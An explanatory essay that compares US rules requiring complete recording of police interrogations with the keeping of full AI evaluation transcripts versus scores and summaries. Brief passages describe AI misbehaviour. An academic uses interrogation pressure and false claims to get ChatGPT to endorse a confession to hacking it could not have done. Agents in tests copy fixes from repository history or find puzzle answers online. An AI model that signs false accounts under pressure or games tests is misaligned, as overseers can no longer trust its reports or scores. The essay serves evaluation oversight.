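# Complete recordings versus summary records: what the rules on police interrogations imply for keeping AI evaluation transcripts

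## Complete recordings and summary records in interrogations and AI evaluations

A complete recording of a police interrogation captures the questioning on audio or video from the first words to the last. For a long time, American police kept shorter records, usually an officer's report or a confession that the suspect signed or repeated on tape after the questioning. That has changed since the mid-1980s. About 30 states, the District of Columbia and federal law enforcement agencies now require video recording for at least some crimes, according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 review of research on false confessions by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues.

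Companies that build AI models, and the outside groups and government institutes that test them, face a similar choice between keeping the whole record of a test and keeping only scores, excerpts and summaries. One test can produce a record as long as a novel, while the public may see only a percentage score.

### Interrogations and the records they leave

A custodial interrogation is police questioning of a person who is not free to leave. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, wrote a model statute on recording these interrogations, the *Uniform Electronic Recordation of Custodial Interrogations Act* (2010). The statute also covers any other conduct by an officer that is reasonably likely to draw an incriminating response. It counts a person as in custody if reasonable people in the same circumstances would think themselves in custody. The wording follows *Miranda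 v. Arizona*, the 1966 Supreme Court decision behind the warnings that police give to suspects in custody. Many recording laws therefore do not cover an interview that a suspect attends voluntarily. Kassin and colleagues consider this perhaps the most worrying gap in the laws, because police and judges tend to see a suspect as freer to leave than laypeople do.

The Reid technique, the most influential American interrogation method, begins with an interview in which the officer tries to judge whether the person is lying. If the officer decides they are, a nine-step interrogation follows. The officer asserts the suspect's guilt, rebuffs denials, presents evidence that may be invented, and suggests excuses for the crime. Eventually the officer offers a choice between two incriminating accounts, such as a cold-blooded killing or an accident. Once the suspect makes a first admission, the officer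 develops it into a full narrative. Most interrogations last between 30 minutes and two hours, according to Kassin and colleagues, but those in one set of proven false confessions lasted from 6 to 24 hours.

The least complete record of an interrogation is an officer's notes or report. Before a 1984 statute required audio recording in England and Wales, interviewers there wrote up their interviews afterwards from notes and memory. *For the Record*, an article on police interview records, reports that a series of miscarriages of justice showed some of these accounts to be highly inaccurate and others to be invented. Even honest notes can omit the interviewer's questions. In a trial that Bloomberg Law describes in *The FBI's Interview Procedures Need Reforming for Fairer Trials*, an FBI agent conceded under cross-examination that the bureau had not written down its questions, and that a recording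 would have been "more complete."

A final-statement record preserves only the confession, written down or taped after the questioning that produced it. Geller (1993), in *Videotaping Interrogations and Confessions*, a study for the US National Institute of Justice, found police departments sharply divided between taping whole interrogations and taping "recaps", in which the suspect repeated the main points for the camera. Full tapes ran for an estimated two to four hours on average and recaps for 15 to 45 minutes. Detectives who preferred recaps pointed to the cost of long tapes and doubted that anyone could pick out the incriminating statements among the digressions and denials. Those who taped everything worried that a recap would omit a remark such as "I was there but I didn't do anything", which may seem trivial at the time but can rule out a later alibi. A suspect who has had time to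 think may refuse to repeat it. Defense lawyers complained that a suspect in a recap can look cold and remorseless after telling the story many times off camera.

Even a complete recording needs a rule about when it starts and stops. Under US Justice Department policy, recording starts when the subject enters the interview area and ends when the interview is complete. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of its Policy* (2024) examined 81 closed cases and found problems, mostly administrative, in 17. In one FBI case, the recording began after the arrestee was already in the room and stopped before the interview was over. In another, the file contained the recording but not the written summary, which the auditors also counted as a problem. Summaries and recordings are normally kept together. Here, "summary record" means an account used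 in place of the full session, whether or not a full record survives.

### Evaluation sessions and the records they leave

An evaluation session is one run in which a person or program tests an AI model with questions or tasks. In the simplest sessions, a program sends the model an exam question and checks its answer against an answer key. The exchange may fit on a page. Other sessions are many-turn conversations in which a person or a second model plays the user.

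The longest sessions involve agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and chooses its own next step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide most such evaluations into four parts:

- the benchmark, which is a set of tasks with solutions;
- the language model;
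- the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and loops wrapped around the model so that it can act as an agent;
- the harness, which is the software that hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles the grading.

At each step the model produces text, often including written reasoning towards an answer (also called its chain of thought). That text usually triggers a tool, and the tool's result goes back to the model for the next step. The loop may run a few times or thousands of times, until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

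In a worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden "flag". They ran the set ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. In each session, the agent had a Linux environment, could run code and submit unlimited guesses, and had an allowance of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The instructions described the work as cybersecurity tasks and did not explicitly mention an evaluation. The grader recorded only one of two marks for each session.

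The score is that mark averaged over many attempts, and it is the shortest record a session leaves. An evaluator may also publish an excerpt of the model's output to illustrate a finding. A developer may condense a series of sessions into a paragraph of its system card, the published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. All of these are summary records. A complete transcript contains the instructions, settings, model outputs, tool calls and results, and grading. Many researchers call it a log, and call the systematic reading of such records log analysis or transcript analysis. The word "transcript" can mislead legal readers, because an evaluation transcript is the original record, while a legal transcript is a typed version of a recording and includes any errors the typist made.

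The case for summaries is largely that evaluations produce more text than anyone can read unaided. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes its study of agents built on 9 models and tested on 71 cybersecurity tasks. The study produced 6,390 transcripts, or ten attempts per model and task, and many were as long as a novel. But a pass rate gives no way to distinguish between very different sessions with the same result. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both fail a task, one through a minor syntax error and the other by deleting a branch of the code repository.

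### Why keep the whole session

Advocates of complete recording give two main reasons. The first is that interrogators who know others may watch the tape are less likely to use abusive or misleading tactics. The second is that judges and jurors who see the whole session can work out how a statement came about and where its details came from, which witnesses often dispute. Kassin and colleagues give both reasons and add that a tape discourages unfounded claims of coercion.

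A case they retell shows why the second reason matters even with an honest officer. James Trainum, a retired detective, had taken a confession from a suspect who was later exonerated. When he reviewed the recording years afterwards, he discovered that he had shown her evidence and disclosed details that she then built into her account. This is confession contamination, in which an interrogator reveals crime details that later appear in the confession as if the suspect had already known them. Trainum had not noticed he was doing this, so his written report could hardly have mentioned it.

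The argument that complete records help explain results applies to AI evaluation with little change. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the problem or copied the repair from the project's stored history, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the score would be the same either way. The deterrence argument applies less well. The AI Security Institute's reasons for distrusting a pass rate alone include software bugs and failure to draw out a model's full abilities, and an evaluator can make either mistake without intending to mislead. The Uniform Law Commission makes a version of the deterrence argument that covers unintentional mistakes. It expects recording to gradually reduce the use of risky techniques that officers do not know are risky, because supervisors and researchers can see them and object. Evaluators could learn from criticism in the same way. Still, the AI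 sources base their case on explanation, and a deterrent effect on evaluators remains a conjecture.

Police objections to recording also vary in how well they apply to AI evaluations. The FBI for years barred recording without a senior supervisor's approval, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes a 2006 policy in which the bureau feared that the equipment would interfere with building rapport. A model's output already passes through a computer that can store it, so recording it requires no extra equipment. Geller's interviews raise a harder objection, because most of the criminal justice staff thought that taping only the recap was enough to keep interrogators careful during the questioning before it. If they were right, a partial record can deter misconduct, and the argument for a complete one has to rest mainly on its value for explaining what happened.

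### How far the parts correspond

There seems to be no literature comparing interrogation recordings with AI evaluation transcripts. The closest published work is an experiment reported by the news site The Intercept (2026). Paul Heaton, the academic director of a criminal justice center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend using Reid tactics on ChatGPT. He accused it of hacking his email and sending texts to his contacts, neither of which it could do. When bargaining failed, Heaton falsely claimed that a real, named person at OpenAI had told him of a design flaw that made the hacking possible. Finally, he offered to draft a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it.

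The finished statement refers to an investigation by OpenAI, accepts its conclusion and offers help with repairs. Someone who read only the statement could mistake it for a notice about a real fault. Only the session shows that Heaton made up the investigation and supplied the words. This was one person's informal trial of one chatbot, and The Intercept presents it as a lesson about pressure on human suspects and does not discuss record-keeping. But the trial does show that a model's final statement can depend heavily on what the questioner did beforehand.

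The table sets out the corresponding parts and how well each pair matches.

| Interrogation | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Evaluator, together with the scaffold and harness | Partial. A Reid interrogator presumes guilt; an evaluator may want a high score, a low one or just an accurate one. |
| Suspect | Model | Doubtful. A suspect has legal rights and cannot go through the same questioning afresh; an evaluator can restart a model from the beginning. |
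| Confession | Headline result, such as a pass rate | Doubtful. The suspect makes the confession; the evaluator calculates the pass rate. |
| Crime details that the interrogator reveals | Test answers that reach the model | Partial. Answers can come from the web or from training data, without any act by the evaluator. |
| Police report or final statement | Score, excerpt or system card paragraph | Good. Each can stand in for a much longer session. |
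| Complete recording | Complete transcript | Good in purpose, though the contents differ. |
| Judge and jury | Readers of a system card | Doubtful. A jury hears both sides and gives a verdict; a system card has no opposing lawyer and its readers give no verdict. |

A headline result resembles a confession more closely when it is something the model wrote, such as an alarming sentence that a developer quotes from a test. A reader then needs to know what came before it, as a juror does with a confession. In AI research, "confession" can also mean a report that a model has learned to give when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut, as in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). Such a report is a model output, so it belongs in the transcript. From here on, "confession" means a suspect's statement to the police.

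### Recording, retention and disclosure

Whether to record a session, how long to keep the record and whom to show it to are separate decisions that are easily confused. Washington State's version of the model act treats them separately. Officers there must record certain custodial interrogations, and agencies must preserve the recordings for the length of any resulting sentence (Gross, 2022, *New Recording and Disclosure Requirements for Certain Law Enforcement Interrogations*). Public access depends largely on other statutes, which allow agencies to withhold some material, including video from open investigations.

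The Illinois General Assembly's recording statute, *725 ILCS 5/103-2.1*, requires police to preserve each interrogation recording until the conviction is final and the appeals are over, or until the law bars prosecution. Rules that the General Assembly publishes also make the recordings confidential and exempt from public inspection. These restrictions blocked a reporter who filed four requests for videotaped police interviews. The city refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Hosey v. The City of Joliet* (2019).

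Destroying recordings after a case ends can limit later reviews of how an agency conducts interviews. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) policy calls for destroying interview recordings once court proceedings end. When the Inspector General's auditors reviewed closed cases, that policy limited the number of DEA interviews they could check.

Evaluators face the same three decisions. Recording is often the easy one, since testing software such as Inspect AI, which Dubois and colleagues used, produces organized logs as it runs. Retention takes more thought. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which was sensible because they were selecting from a larger archive. If they had applied the same filter to the archive itself, they would have lost every session that broke off midway and any chance of finding out why.

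An evaluator can disclose transcripts without publishing them by using gated access, which lets only approved reviewers read them. One reason to prefer gated access is that it reduces the risk of test leakage, in which test questions or answers end up in material that models are trained on or can look up. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found answers to security puzzles in online blogs, and a published transcript of a successful attempt could give later agents the answers too. This risk is a reason to limit who reads a transcript, but it has little bearing on whether the evaluator should keep it.

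## How US law came to require complete recording of interrogations

State courts wrote the first American rules requiring police to record entire interrogations. England and Wales had legislated slightly earlier, in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The United States has no equivalent national law, and its Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires recording. Each state sets its own rules, which differ in the crimes they cover, the excuses they allow for not recording, and what happens in court when there is no recording.

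### Alaska and Minnesota

In 1980, the Alaska Supreme Court told police to tape the questioning of suspects wherever feasible, particularly in places of detention. It put the instruction in a footnote and repeated it in two later cases. In 1985, it heard the appeals of Donald Stephan and Malcolm Harris, whom police had questioned about separate crimes. In both cases, the officers had a working recorder in the room but used it for only part of the questioning. Stephan said police had promised him leniency and taken his confession without a lawyer after he asked for one. Harris said an officer had made threats and promises off tape. The officers denied this, and the trial judges believed them.

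Justice Burke (1985), in *Stephan v. State*, wrote for the court that an unexcused failure to record an interrogation in a place of detention violates the suspect's right to due process under the Alaska constitution. He accepted that the federal Constitution did not require recording. Prosecutors have to show that a suspect understood and waived the rights to silence and a lawyer, so he reasoned that what happened in the room is material evidence. Without a recording, the hearing becomes a "swearing match" between an officer and a defendant. Alaska already required police to preserve drivers' breath samples, because the samples mattered and cost little to keep. Burke thought being able to check a confession was at least as important, and police could make that possible by turning the recorder on a few minutes earlier.

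In the opinion, Burke wrote that "dishonesty is not our main concern", because honest people also forget details and remember events in a light that favors them. This is the reasoning in the recording cases that applies most easily to AI evaluation, where a developer often writes the summary of tests on its own model. One officer in the case testified that police normally worked the suspect's account into the form they wanted, then recorded only the formal confession.

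A lower appeals court had agreed that the police broke the 1980 instruction but left any penalty to trial judges. Burke chose a general rule of exclusion, which bars prosecutors from using a statement taken in violation of the instruction. Police and lower courts had disregarded the instruction for five years, and he doubted that punishing individual officers would change how their agencies worked. But he limited the rule so that, in practice, a missing recording matters most when the two sides disagree about what happened. Prosecutors can still use what a suspect said on tape before the recording stopped. They can use a recorded statement with a gap if everyone agrees that nothing important happened during the gap. They can also use an unrecorded statement if no witness testifies that it is inaccurate or that police obtained it improperly.

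The Alaska rule also requires the recording to show that it covers the entire interview. It must include explanations at the beginning and end, and before and after any break, so that a court does not have to guess what happened during the break.

The Minnesota Supreme Court also tried advice first. Its opinion in *State v. Inman* recounts that it urged police in 1988 and 1991 to preserve their conversations with suspects, then made recording compulsory in *State v. Scales* in 1994. Police must record the explanation of rights, any waiver and all questioning when they question a suspect at a place of detention, and elsewhere when feasible. The court relied on its supervisory power over the administration of justice, whereas Alaska's had relied on the state constitution. It also chose a softer penalty than Alaska's. According to the Innocence Project's *Recording of Interrogations in Minnesota*,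 courts exclude an unrecorded statement only if the violation is "substantial".

Later Minnesota cases had to decide what counted as an interrogation and when a failure to record could be excused. In one, police secretly taped a suspect talking to a companion in the back of a marked police car. Justice Gardebring (1998), in *State of Minnesota v. Aron Nahum Edrozo*, held that this was not equivalent to an interrogation, and that the *Scales* rule did not reach remarks a suspect volunteers to an officer away from a place of detention. In another, a police sergeant pressed "record" without noticing that the machine's power was off, and so failed to record the start of the session, including the suspect's waiver of his rights. The defendant wanted the whole confession suppressed, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals refused because the failure was due solely to a technical problem.

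### Illinois, the model act and the Justice Department

Illinois became the first state to require recording by statute on July 17, 2003. *Why Judges and Juries Should Have Access to Complete Electronic Recordings* (Kanabe, 2003) describes the law as part of an effort to reform the state's death penalty system after exonerations had made false confessions a public issue. The law took effect two years later and applied to murder suspects questioned in police facilities. The legislature later extended it to vehicular homicides and certain other felonies.

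The Uniform Law Commission approved its model act in July 2010 and recommended it to every state. States can adapt a model act when they adopt it, and Delaware's governor signed that state's version in November 2021. The Delaware Code's *Electronic recording requirement* applies to any crime and any place of detention. Officers must record both sound and picture in a jail, police station or holding cell, but sound alone is enough in a police car or a school. An officer who fails to record the whole session must write a report as soon as practicable, giving the reason and summarizing the questioning and the suspect's statements. An officer who questions a suspect in custody somewhere other than a place of detention must also explain that decision.

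Delaware accepts a summary in place of a recording if it comes with an explanation of why no better record exists. An AI evaluator who has lost a transcript could provide a summary and a similar explanation with almost no effort.

Federal agencies resisted recording the longest. Kanabe complained in 2003 that federal agents used video cameras and sophisticated audio recorders to gather evidence, yet typically kept only a "pen-to-paper" record of their own interviews. FBI agents took notes and later wrote up the interview on a form called FD-302. *Federal Agents to Start Recording Post-Arrest Statements*, a note by the defense firm ZMO Law, explains that if the agent wrote something down wrongly, the defendant had little to rebut it with.

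James Cole, the deputy attorney general, made the change in a memo of May 12, 2014. The Justice Department told prosecutors and agents about it quietly, and the public learned of it after reporters obtained the memo, according to Montana Public Radio's *New DOJ Policy Urges Agents To Videotape Interrogations* (2014). Since July 2014, the department has presumed that the FBI, DEA, ATF and Marshals Service will record the statements of people in their custody. The presumption covers the period between arrest and the first court appearance, in any place of detention with suitable equipment. Agents may record openly or covertly. The presumption remains in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors.

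The policy has four exceptions, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General sets out in its audit:

- the person agrees to talk only if agents do not record;
- the questions concern an immediate threat to public safety, or national security intelligence that a recording might expose;
- recording is not reasonably practicable, for example because equipment fails or the interview has to move;
- the senior agent and the US attorney agree that a significant law enforcement purpose requires setting the recording aside.

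The last exception gives officials the most discretion, and the policy requires them to use it sparingly. Many of the agents the auditors interviewed did not fully understand the exceptions, and some did not know they existed. The auditors found no sign that this had led to improper use of the exceptions.

### How far recording has spread

Two tables show how recording rules spread. The first is by Thomas Sullivan, a Chicago lawyer and former federal prosecutor who collected recording laws and police practices from 2003 onwards. His *Compendium*, hosted by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), gives a year for nearly every state rule. By the end of 2010, 14 states and the District of Columbia had a rule, and by January 2019 the number of states had reached 26. The second table, in *Jurisdictions that Record Police Interrogations* by the Duke law professor Brandon Garrett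 (2024), lists 30 states, the District of Columbia and all federal law enforcement agencies.

Thirty is slightly too low, because Garrett's table omits Delaware and Nevada. Nevada's governor signed a recording bill in 2019, according to the Nevada Appeal. Adding both states brings the total to 32, but some of the rules counted are narrow. California's covers homicides, Rhode Island's covers capital offenses and comes from a police accreditation body, and Hawaii's entry in 2024 reflected only the policies of its police departments. A person arrested for burglary in one of the 32 states could therefore have no right to a recording.

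Hawaii has since changed its position. In 2021, a detective questioned Charles Zuffante about methamphetamine that police had found in his girlfriend's car. The interview room had a camera, but the detective said it was not working. He took no notes and wrote his report a week later. At trial, the detective testified that Zuffante had admitted that all of the drugs were his. Zuffante called out from his seat, "That's a lie." The jury convicted Zuffante, and he received a 20-year sentence.

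In September 2025, Justice Eddins wrote for a three-justice majority of the Hawai‘i Supreme Court in *State of Hawai‘i v. Charles Zuffante* that the state constitution requires police to record audio and video of every interrogation in a station, and to record interrogations elsewhere when feasible. The decision overruled a 1994 case in which the court had praised recording but declined to require it.

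Eddins adopted much of the Alaska reasoning and added that the lack of a recording puts pressure on a defendant's right not to testify. If the only evidence of what he said in the interview room is a detective's memory, he must either give up that right or leave the detective's account unanswered. Eddins also thought recordings would help with cross-examination, because the defense lawyer would know what was said before the officer takes the stand.

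Of the other two justices, Chief Justice Recktenwald (2025) dissented in part in *State of Hawaiʻi v. Charles Zuffante* but thought the whole court agreed about the problems unrecorded interrogations cause. Justice Ginoza (2025) objected to making recording a constitutional requirement. According to Yeargain (2025), in *Hawaii Supreme Court Expands Rights of Defendants, and Once Again Rebukes SCOTUS*, she thought the court knew too little about what police could manage and should have heard from police, prosecutors and public defenders first. Eddins answered that every county force in Hawaii already used body-worn cameras. Yeargain counts Hawaii as the ninth state to require recording for all crimes, but that count seems to leave out Delaware, which also requires it.

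Legislatures have been slower in the past two years. New Hampshire came closest to a new law. *HB 1236-FN* (2026) would have required police to record all custodial interrogations in full and barred unrecorded statements unless police gave a reasonable justification. The House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate replaced its contents. The version the governor signed in July covers body-worn cameras in county corrections departments and does not require interrogations to be recorded. A separate Senate bill, which included grants for equipment, went to a study committee in January.

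In Pennsylvania, two bills to adopt the model act have been in committee since 2025. The House version would apply to crimes of violence, according to the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *HB 413* (2025). Two Mississippi bills died in committee on February 3, 2026.

### How the rules differ

The table compares six of the rules.

| Rule | Crimes | Places | Main exceptions | Consequence of an unexcused failure |
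|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1985 | All | Places of detention | Recording was not feasible | Exclusion, with limits |
| Minnesota, 1994 | All | Places of detention; elsewhere where feasible | Outside places of detention, recording was not feasible | Exclusion if the violation is substantial |
| Illinois, 2003 | Homicides, later other felonies | Police facilities | Include spontaneous statements | Presumption against admitting the statement |
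| Justice Department, 2014 | All federal crimes | Places of detention with suitable equipment | Refusal, safety or security, impracticability, senior officials' agreement | None in court under the policy |
| Delaware, 2021 | All | Places of detention | Include spontaneous statements and routine booking questions | Written report giving the reason |
| Hawaii, 2025 | All | Stations; elsewhere when feasible | Outside stations, recording was not feasible | Exclusion of the statement only |

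There is little disagreement about when recording should start. The Alaska, Minnesota, Delaware and Hawaii rules all require police to record the warnings about rights as well as the questions. The Justice Department starts recording earlier, when the person enters the interview area. Both approaches prevent an officer from rehearsing a confession in the interview room and then switching on the recorder. Neither covers what happens on the way to the interview room. Kanabe expected defendants to claim that police had made promises in the car or during a bathroom break, and a recording that starts at the station cannot settle those claims.

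A rule that requires recording only in certain places affects where police question people. In 1994, the Hawaii court worried that requiring recording only in police stations would encourage officers to question people elsewhere, and it treated this as a reason not to adopt a rule. In 2025, it treated the same worry as a reason for the rule to cover interrogations everywhere.

Most of the exceptions cover unplanned events. Garrett lists 12 states that excuse police from recording spontaneous statements, and several states excuse equipment failure. New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon and Wisconsin go further and accept "good cause", which gives judges more discretion. Alaska limits that discretion by putting the burden on the state to persuade the judge that recording was not feasible.

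Whether equipment failure excuses a missing recording can depend on the wording of the rule. Alaska excuses a failure that was "unavoidable", and Minnesota excused one in which an officer forgot to check a switch. Eddins wrote that recording in a station is now always feasible, so the detective's explanation that the camera was not working seems not to count as an excuse.

### Exclusion or a jury instruction

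If police fail to record without a good reason, a court can either exclude the statement or admit it and tell the jury to treat it with caution. Massachusetts chose the second approach in *Commonwealth v. DiGiambattista* in 2004. A defendant there can ask the judge to tell jurors that the state's highest court prefers recordings and that they should weigh an unrecorded confession with great care. The model act directs judges to consider the failure when they decide whether to admit the statement, and provides for a caution to the jury if they admit it. One of the failed Mississippi bills also used jury instructions.

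Alabama has no recording requirement. In 2010, its criminal appeals court held that a gap in a recording affects how much weight a statement deserves, not whether jurors may hear it. In an earlier Alabama case, police had put the tape in the machine the wrong way round, and the court still admitted the partly recorded statement.

Burke gave the fullest case for exclusion. The rule is clear, so police know in advance what will happen if they fail to record. It also puts the defendant roughly where he would have been with a full record, because a jury that never hears the statement cannot be misled by it. The obvious drawback is that a court may throw out a true confession because police didn't follow procedure. Burke expected this to be rare once police complied. Eddins limited the loss of evidence further by excluding only the statement itself. If a suspect in an unrecorded interrogation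 tells police where he hid a weapon, prosecutors may still be able to use the weapon.

Sullivan's 2005 proposal for a model statute made unrecorded statements presumptively inadmissible. By 2009, in an article with his colleague Andrew Vail, he preferred to admit them and have the judge caution the jury. He changed his position partly because a bill with a milder penalty had a better chance of passing. Police and prosecutors opposed recording bills largely because they feared losing sound confessions. He also expected the caution to be enough to make police record, since no prosecutor wants a judge to tell jurors that the police should have made a recording.

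A jury instruction works only if jurors follow it, and they have already heard the confession by the time they receive it. It also doesn't help a defendant who pleads guilty, as many do after confessing, because there is no jury. A motion to exclude the confession, by contrast, comes before trial and can affect plea negotiations. Taslitz's *High Expectations and Some Wounded Hopes*, a law review article on the model act, discusses both the merits of instructions and the limits of relying on them alone.

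AI evaluation currently has no equivalent of either penalty, in that no judge can strike an unsupported score from a system card. A reader who discounts a result because its transcripts are missing is acting more like a juror following the Massachusetts instruction.

### Police objections and Sullivan's survey

Police have mainly objected that recording costs too much, that suspects will stop talking, and that jurors will dislike lawful tactics when they see them. The best-known replies to these objections come from Sullivan. By 2019, he and his associates had heard from more than 1,000 police and sheriff's departments across every state.

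The way he gathered the replies affects how much they can prove. He telephoned departments that he believed already recorded interrogations, and only occasionally reached others. A company that trains interrogators also handed out written questionnaires. He sent typed summaries to the people he had called so that they could correct them. He left out of his lists any department that recorded only final confessions or recorded selectively. He ended up with a large collection of self-reports, mostly from departments that had chosen to record and kept doing it. He could easily have missed departments that tried recording and gave it up.

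With those limits, the replies were consistent. In NACDL's 2012 article *A Compendium of law*, Sullivan wrote that officers who recorded supported the practice, while the objections came from officers who had not tried it. He reported that recording let detectives concentrate on the suspect instead of their notes, allowed colleagues to watch from another room and suggest questions, gave officers a chance to look for clues they had missed, and protected them from false accusations. The replies count against the prediction that police who recorded would regret it, but they don't show that recording improved investigations.

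The objection about cost is weaker where a department already owns the equipment. In the Alaska cases the recorders were already in the room, so the only extra cost was a longer tape. An agency with many unequipped rooms has to spend more. Nearly ten years after the federal policy began, the FBI had suitable equipment in only 187 of its 380 places of detention, and told the Inspector General's auditors that it lacked the money for the rest. Officials who reviewed the New Hampshire bill could not estimate its cost, but listed equipment, information technology and training as possible expenses. In his *Memorandum in Support of SB 2125* (2012), written for North Dakota legislators, Sullivan claimed that recording would "dramatically reduce costs" to state and local governments. The savings would come from shorter hearings, fewer disputes about confessions and fewer damages payments to wrongly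 convicted people. These savings are plausible, but they go mostly to courts and taxpayers, while the police department pays for the cameras.

The only real reason police gave the Alaska court for not recording was the fear that suspects would stop talking. Burke rejected this on principle. Police must tell suspects that they have a right to remain silent, so it is hard to defend a practice by saying it keeps them talking. Garrett adds that, in practice, the predicted refusals have not happened where police introduced recording. Many rules also let an officer stop recording if a suspect will not talk otherwise. Covert recording avoids the problem, although some states require everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded and would need an exemption for police. Experiments are needed to find out how many suspects say less when recorded, because departments' impressions cannot show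 this.

The FBI raised the third objection in its 2006 internal policy, warning that lawful interviewing techniques might not look proper to ordinary people on a recording. Jurors may well be put off by an officer who lies about the evidence or sympathizes with a killer, even where the law allows both. Supporters of recording reply that tapes more often help the prosecution by showing a calm interview and a detailed confession. That may be true, but the objection still applies to the other tapes. In those cases, it amounts to saying that jurors would give a confession less weight if they knew how police had obtained it, which is a reason to show them the recording.

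## Wrongful convictions in which only the confession was preserved

Much of the argument for recording whole interrogations rests on cases in which people confessed and later turned out to be innocent. In many of these cases, police kept a persuasive record of the confession and little or nothing of the hours before it. Courts accepted the confessions, and DNA testing revealed the mistakes years later.

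### The Central Park jogger case

In 1989, someone beat and raped an investment banker in New York's Central Park and left her for dead. She survived but has no memory of the attack. Within 72 hours, police had confessions from five Black and Hispanic boys aged 14 to 16. No physical traces connected the boys to the scene, and tests on semen found on the victim excluded all five. Prosecutors relied on the confessions, and two juries convicted the boys.

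Four of the boys confessed on video. Kassin, a psychologist who studies false confessions, writes in *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations* that by then they had spent 14 to 30 hours in custody while several detectives questioned them, and that nobody filmed any of it. On the tapes, one boy acted out pulling off the jogger's running pants. Another expressed remorse and said that his friends had pressured him into his "first rape". Television stations broadcast parts of the tapes. Kassin admits that the tapes fooled him too.

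Thirteen years later Matias Reyes, who was in prison for three rapes and a murder, confessed to the attack. He gave police accurate details they had not known, and his DNA matched the semen. The Manhattan district attorney's office re-examined the case and joined the defense in asking a court to overturn the convictions, which it did in 2002.

Kassin judges a confession by how police obtained it, whether its details fit the crime, and where the suspect learned the details that do fit. Viewers of the tapes could check only whether the details fit, and the errors should have raised doubts. One boy said the attackers had punched the jogger. When the prosecutor pressed him for an object, he said a rock, and moments later he said bricks. Another described knife cuts that did not exist. None of the boys knew where the attack had happened, or that the attacker had tied the victim's hands and gagged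 her with her own shirt.

The tapes were almost no help in determining how police had obtained the confessions. A jury had to choose between the detectives' and the boys' conflicting accounts of whether parents had been able to see their sons, whether officers had used threats or force, and whether officers had promised to let the boys go home.

Viewers also could not tell where the accurate details in the taped confessions came from. Antron McCray said on tape that the jogger wore a white shirt. Garrett, the law professor whose table of recording laws appeared earlier, describes the prosecutor's argument in *The Substance of False Confessions*. She told the jury that McCray must have seen the shirt before the attack, because blood and mud had soaked it by the time police photographed it. He could also have heard about it from a detective, but the earlier questioning was not recorded, so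 nobody could check. Detectives had taken one boy to the crime scene before he confessed on camera, and the prosecutor showed him photographs of the victim. Garrett reports that all five went to the scene.

The record for the fifth boy, Yusef Salaam, was even less complete. Police attributed incriminating remarks to him in a report they wrote after the interrogation. He did not sign a statement, and he denies making the remarks.

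### How true details get into a false confession

Investigators usually keep some details of a serious crime secret. If a suspect describes them without help, he was probably there. The Reid manual tells officers to keep this test reliable by asking open questions and letting the suspect supply the facts.

The test fails when an innocent suspect has given in and said "I did it". The officer then asks for a full account, which the suspect cannot give, so he guesses and gets things wrong. An officer who is sure the suspect is guilty may take the wrong answers for evasion or poor memory and try to help with a leading question, a photograph or a trip to the scene. The suspect picks up the right answer and repeats it. If the recording starts after that, it includes the right answer but not how the suspect learned it.

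In Bruce Godschalk's case in Pennsylvania, the detective described the untaped conversation in court. Before turning on the recorder, he had asked Godschalk whether the window he climbed through had a screen. On the tape, he asked only whether the window was open or closed, and Godschalk answered, "Closed, with a screen on it." Someone who heard only the tape would have thought that Godschalk had brought up the screen himself. The prosecutor told jurors that Godschalk could not possibly have guessed so many secret facts. DNA testing later proved his innocence. An excerpt from an AI evaluation could mislead in the same way if it began just after the evaluator had given the model a hint.

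Usually the only evidence about the untaped part of an interrogation is the officer's word. In 27 of the 38 cases whose court records Garrett obtained for his first study, officers denied under oath that they had disclosed facts to the suspect. At least one of those denials was later contradicted, in the case of Earl Washington Jr., an intellectually disabled farmhand who came within nine days of execution in Virginia for a rape and murder. According to his typed statement, he identified a shirt left at the scene because it was missing a patch, a detail police had kept from the public. Almost ten years after the conviction, one of the two officers who had questioned him told a state lawyer that he or his colleague must have mentioned the shirt first. In 2006, a federal jury found that this officer had fabricated the confession, and awarded Washington $2.25 million.

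Detective James Trainum discovered from his own recording that he had unknowingly contaminated a confession. In a column that Garrett quotes, he explains that he and his colleagues believed so firmly in the suspect's guilt that they ignored everything pointing the other way. They revealed their evidence to her to show how strong the case was. Their department's procedures at the time did not call for videotaping, but they had chosen to tape the session, and Trainum writes that "without the video we would never have known."

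His case is better evidence for complete recording than most of the exonerations, because the recording revealed the mistake. In the DNA cases, researchers usually infer contamination from the fact that an innocent person's confession contained secret facts, which someone must have supplied. That inference is strong when there are many unusual facts, but weaker when the suspect could have guessed them or heard a rumor. Eddie Joe Lloyd, for instance, said after his exoneration that he had overheard someone in a store mention the bottle left at a murder scene, although he also said that a detective had fed him other facts.

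### Garrett's count

Garrett began with the 40 people who had falsely confessed among the first 250 cleared by DNA testing after conviction in the United States, and added 26 more false confessors in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015). In 62 of the 66 cases, or 94%, police said that the suspect had given details that supposedly only the culprit or an investigator could have known. The interrogation lasted more than three hours in 61 cases. In 50 cases, the confession also contained details that did not fit the crime, and prosecutors tended to explain these away as deliberate lies.

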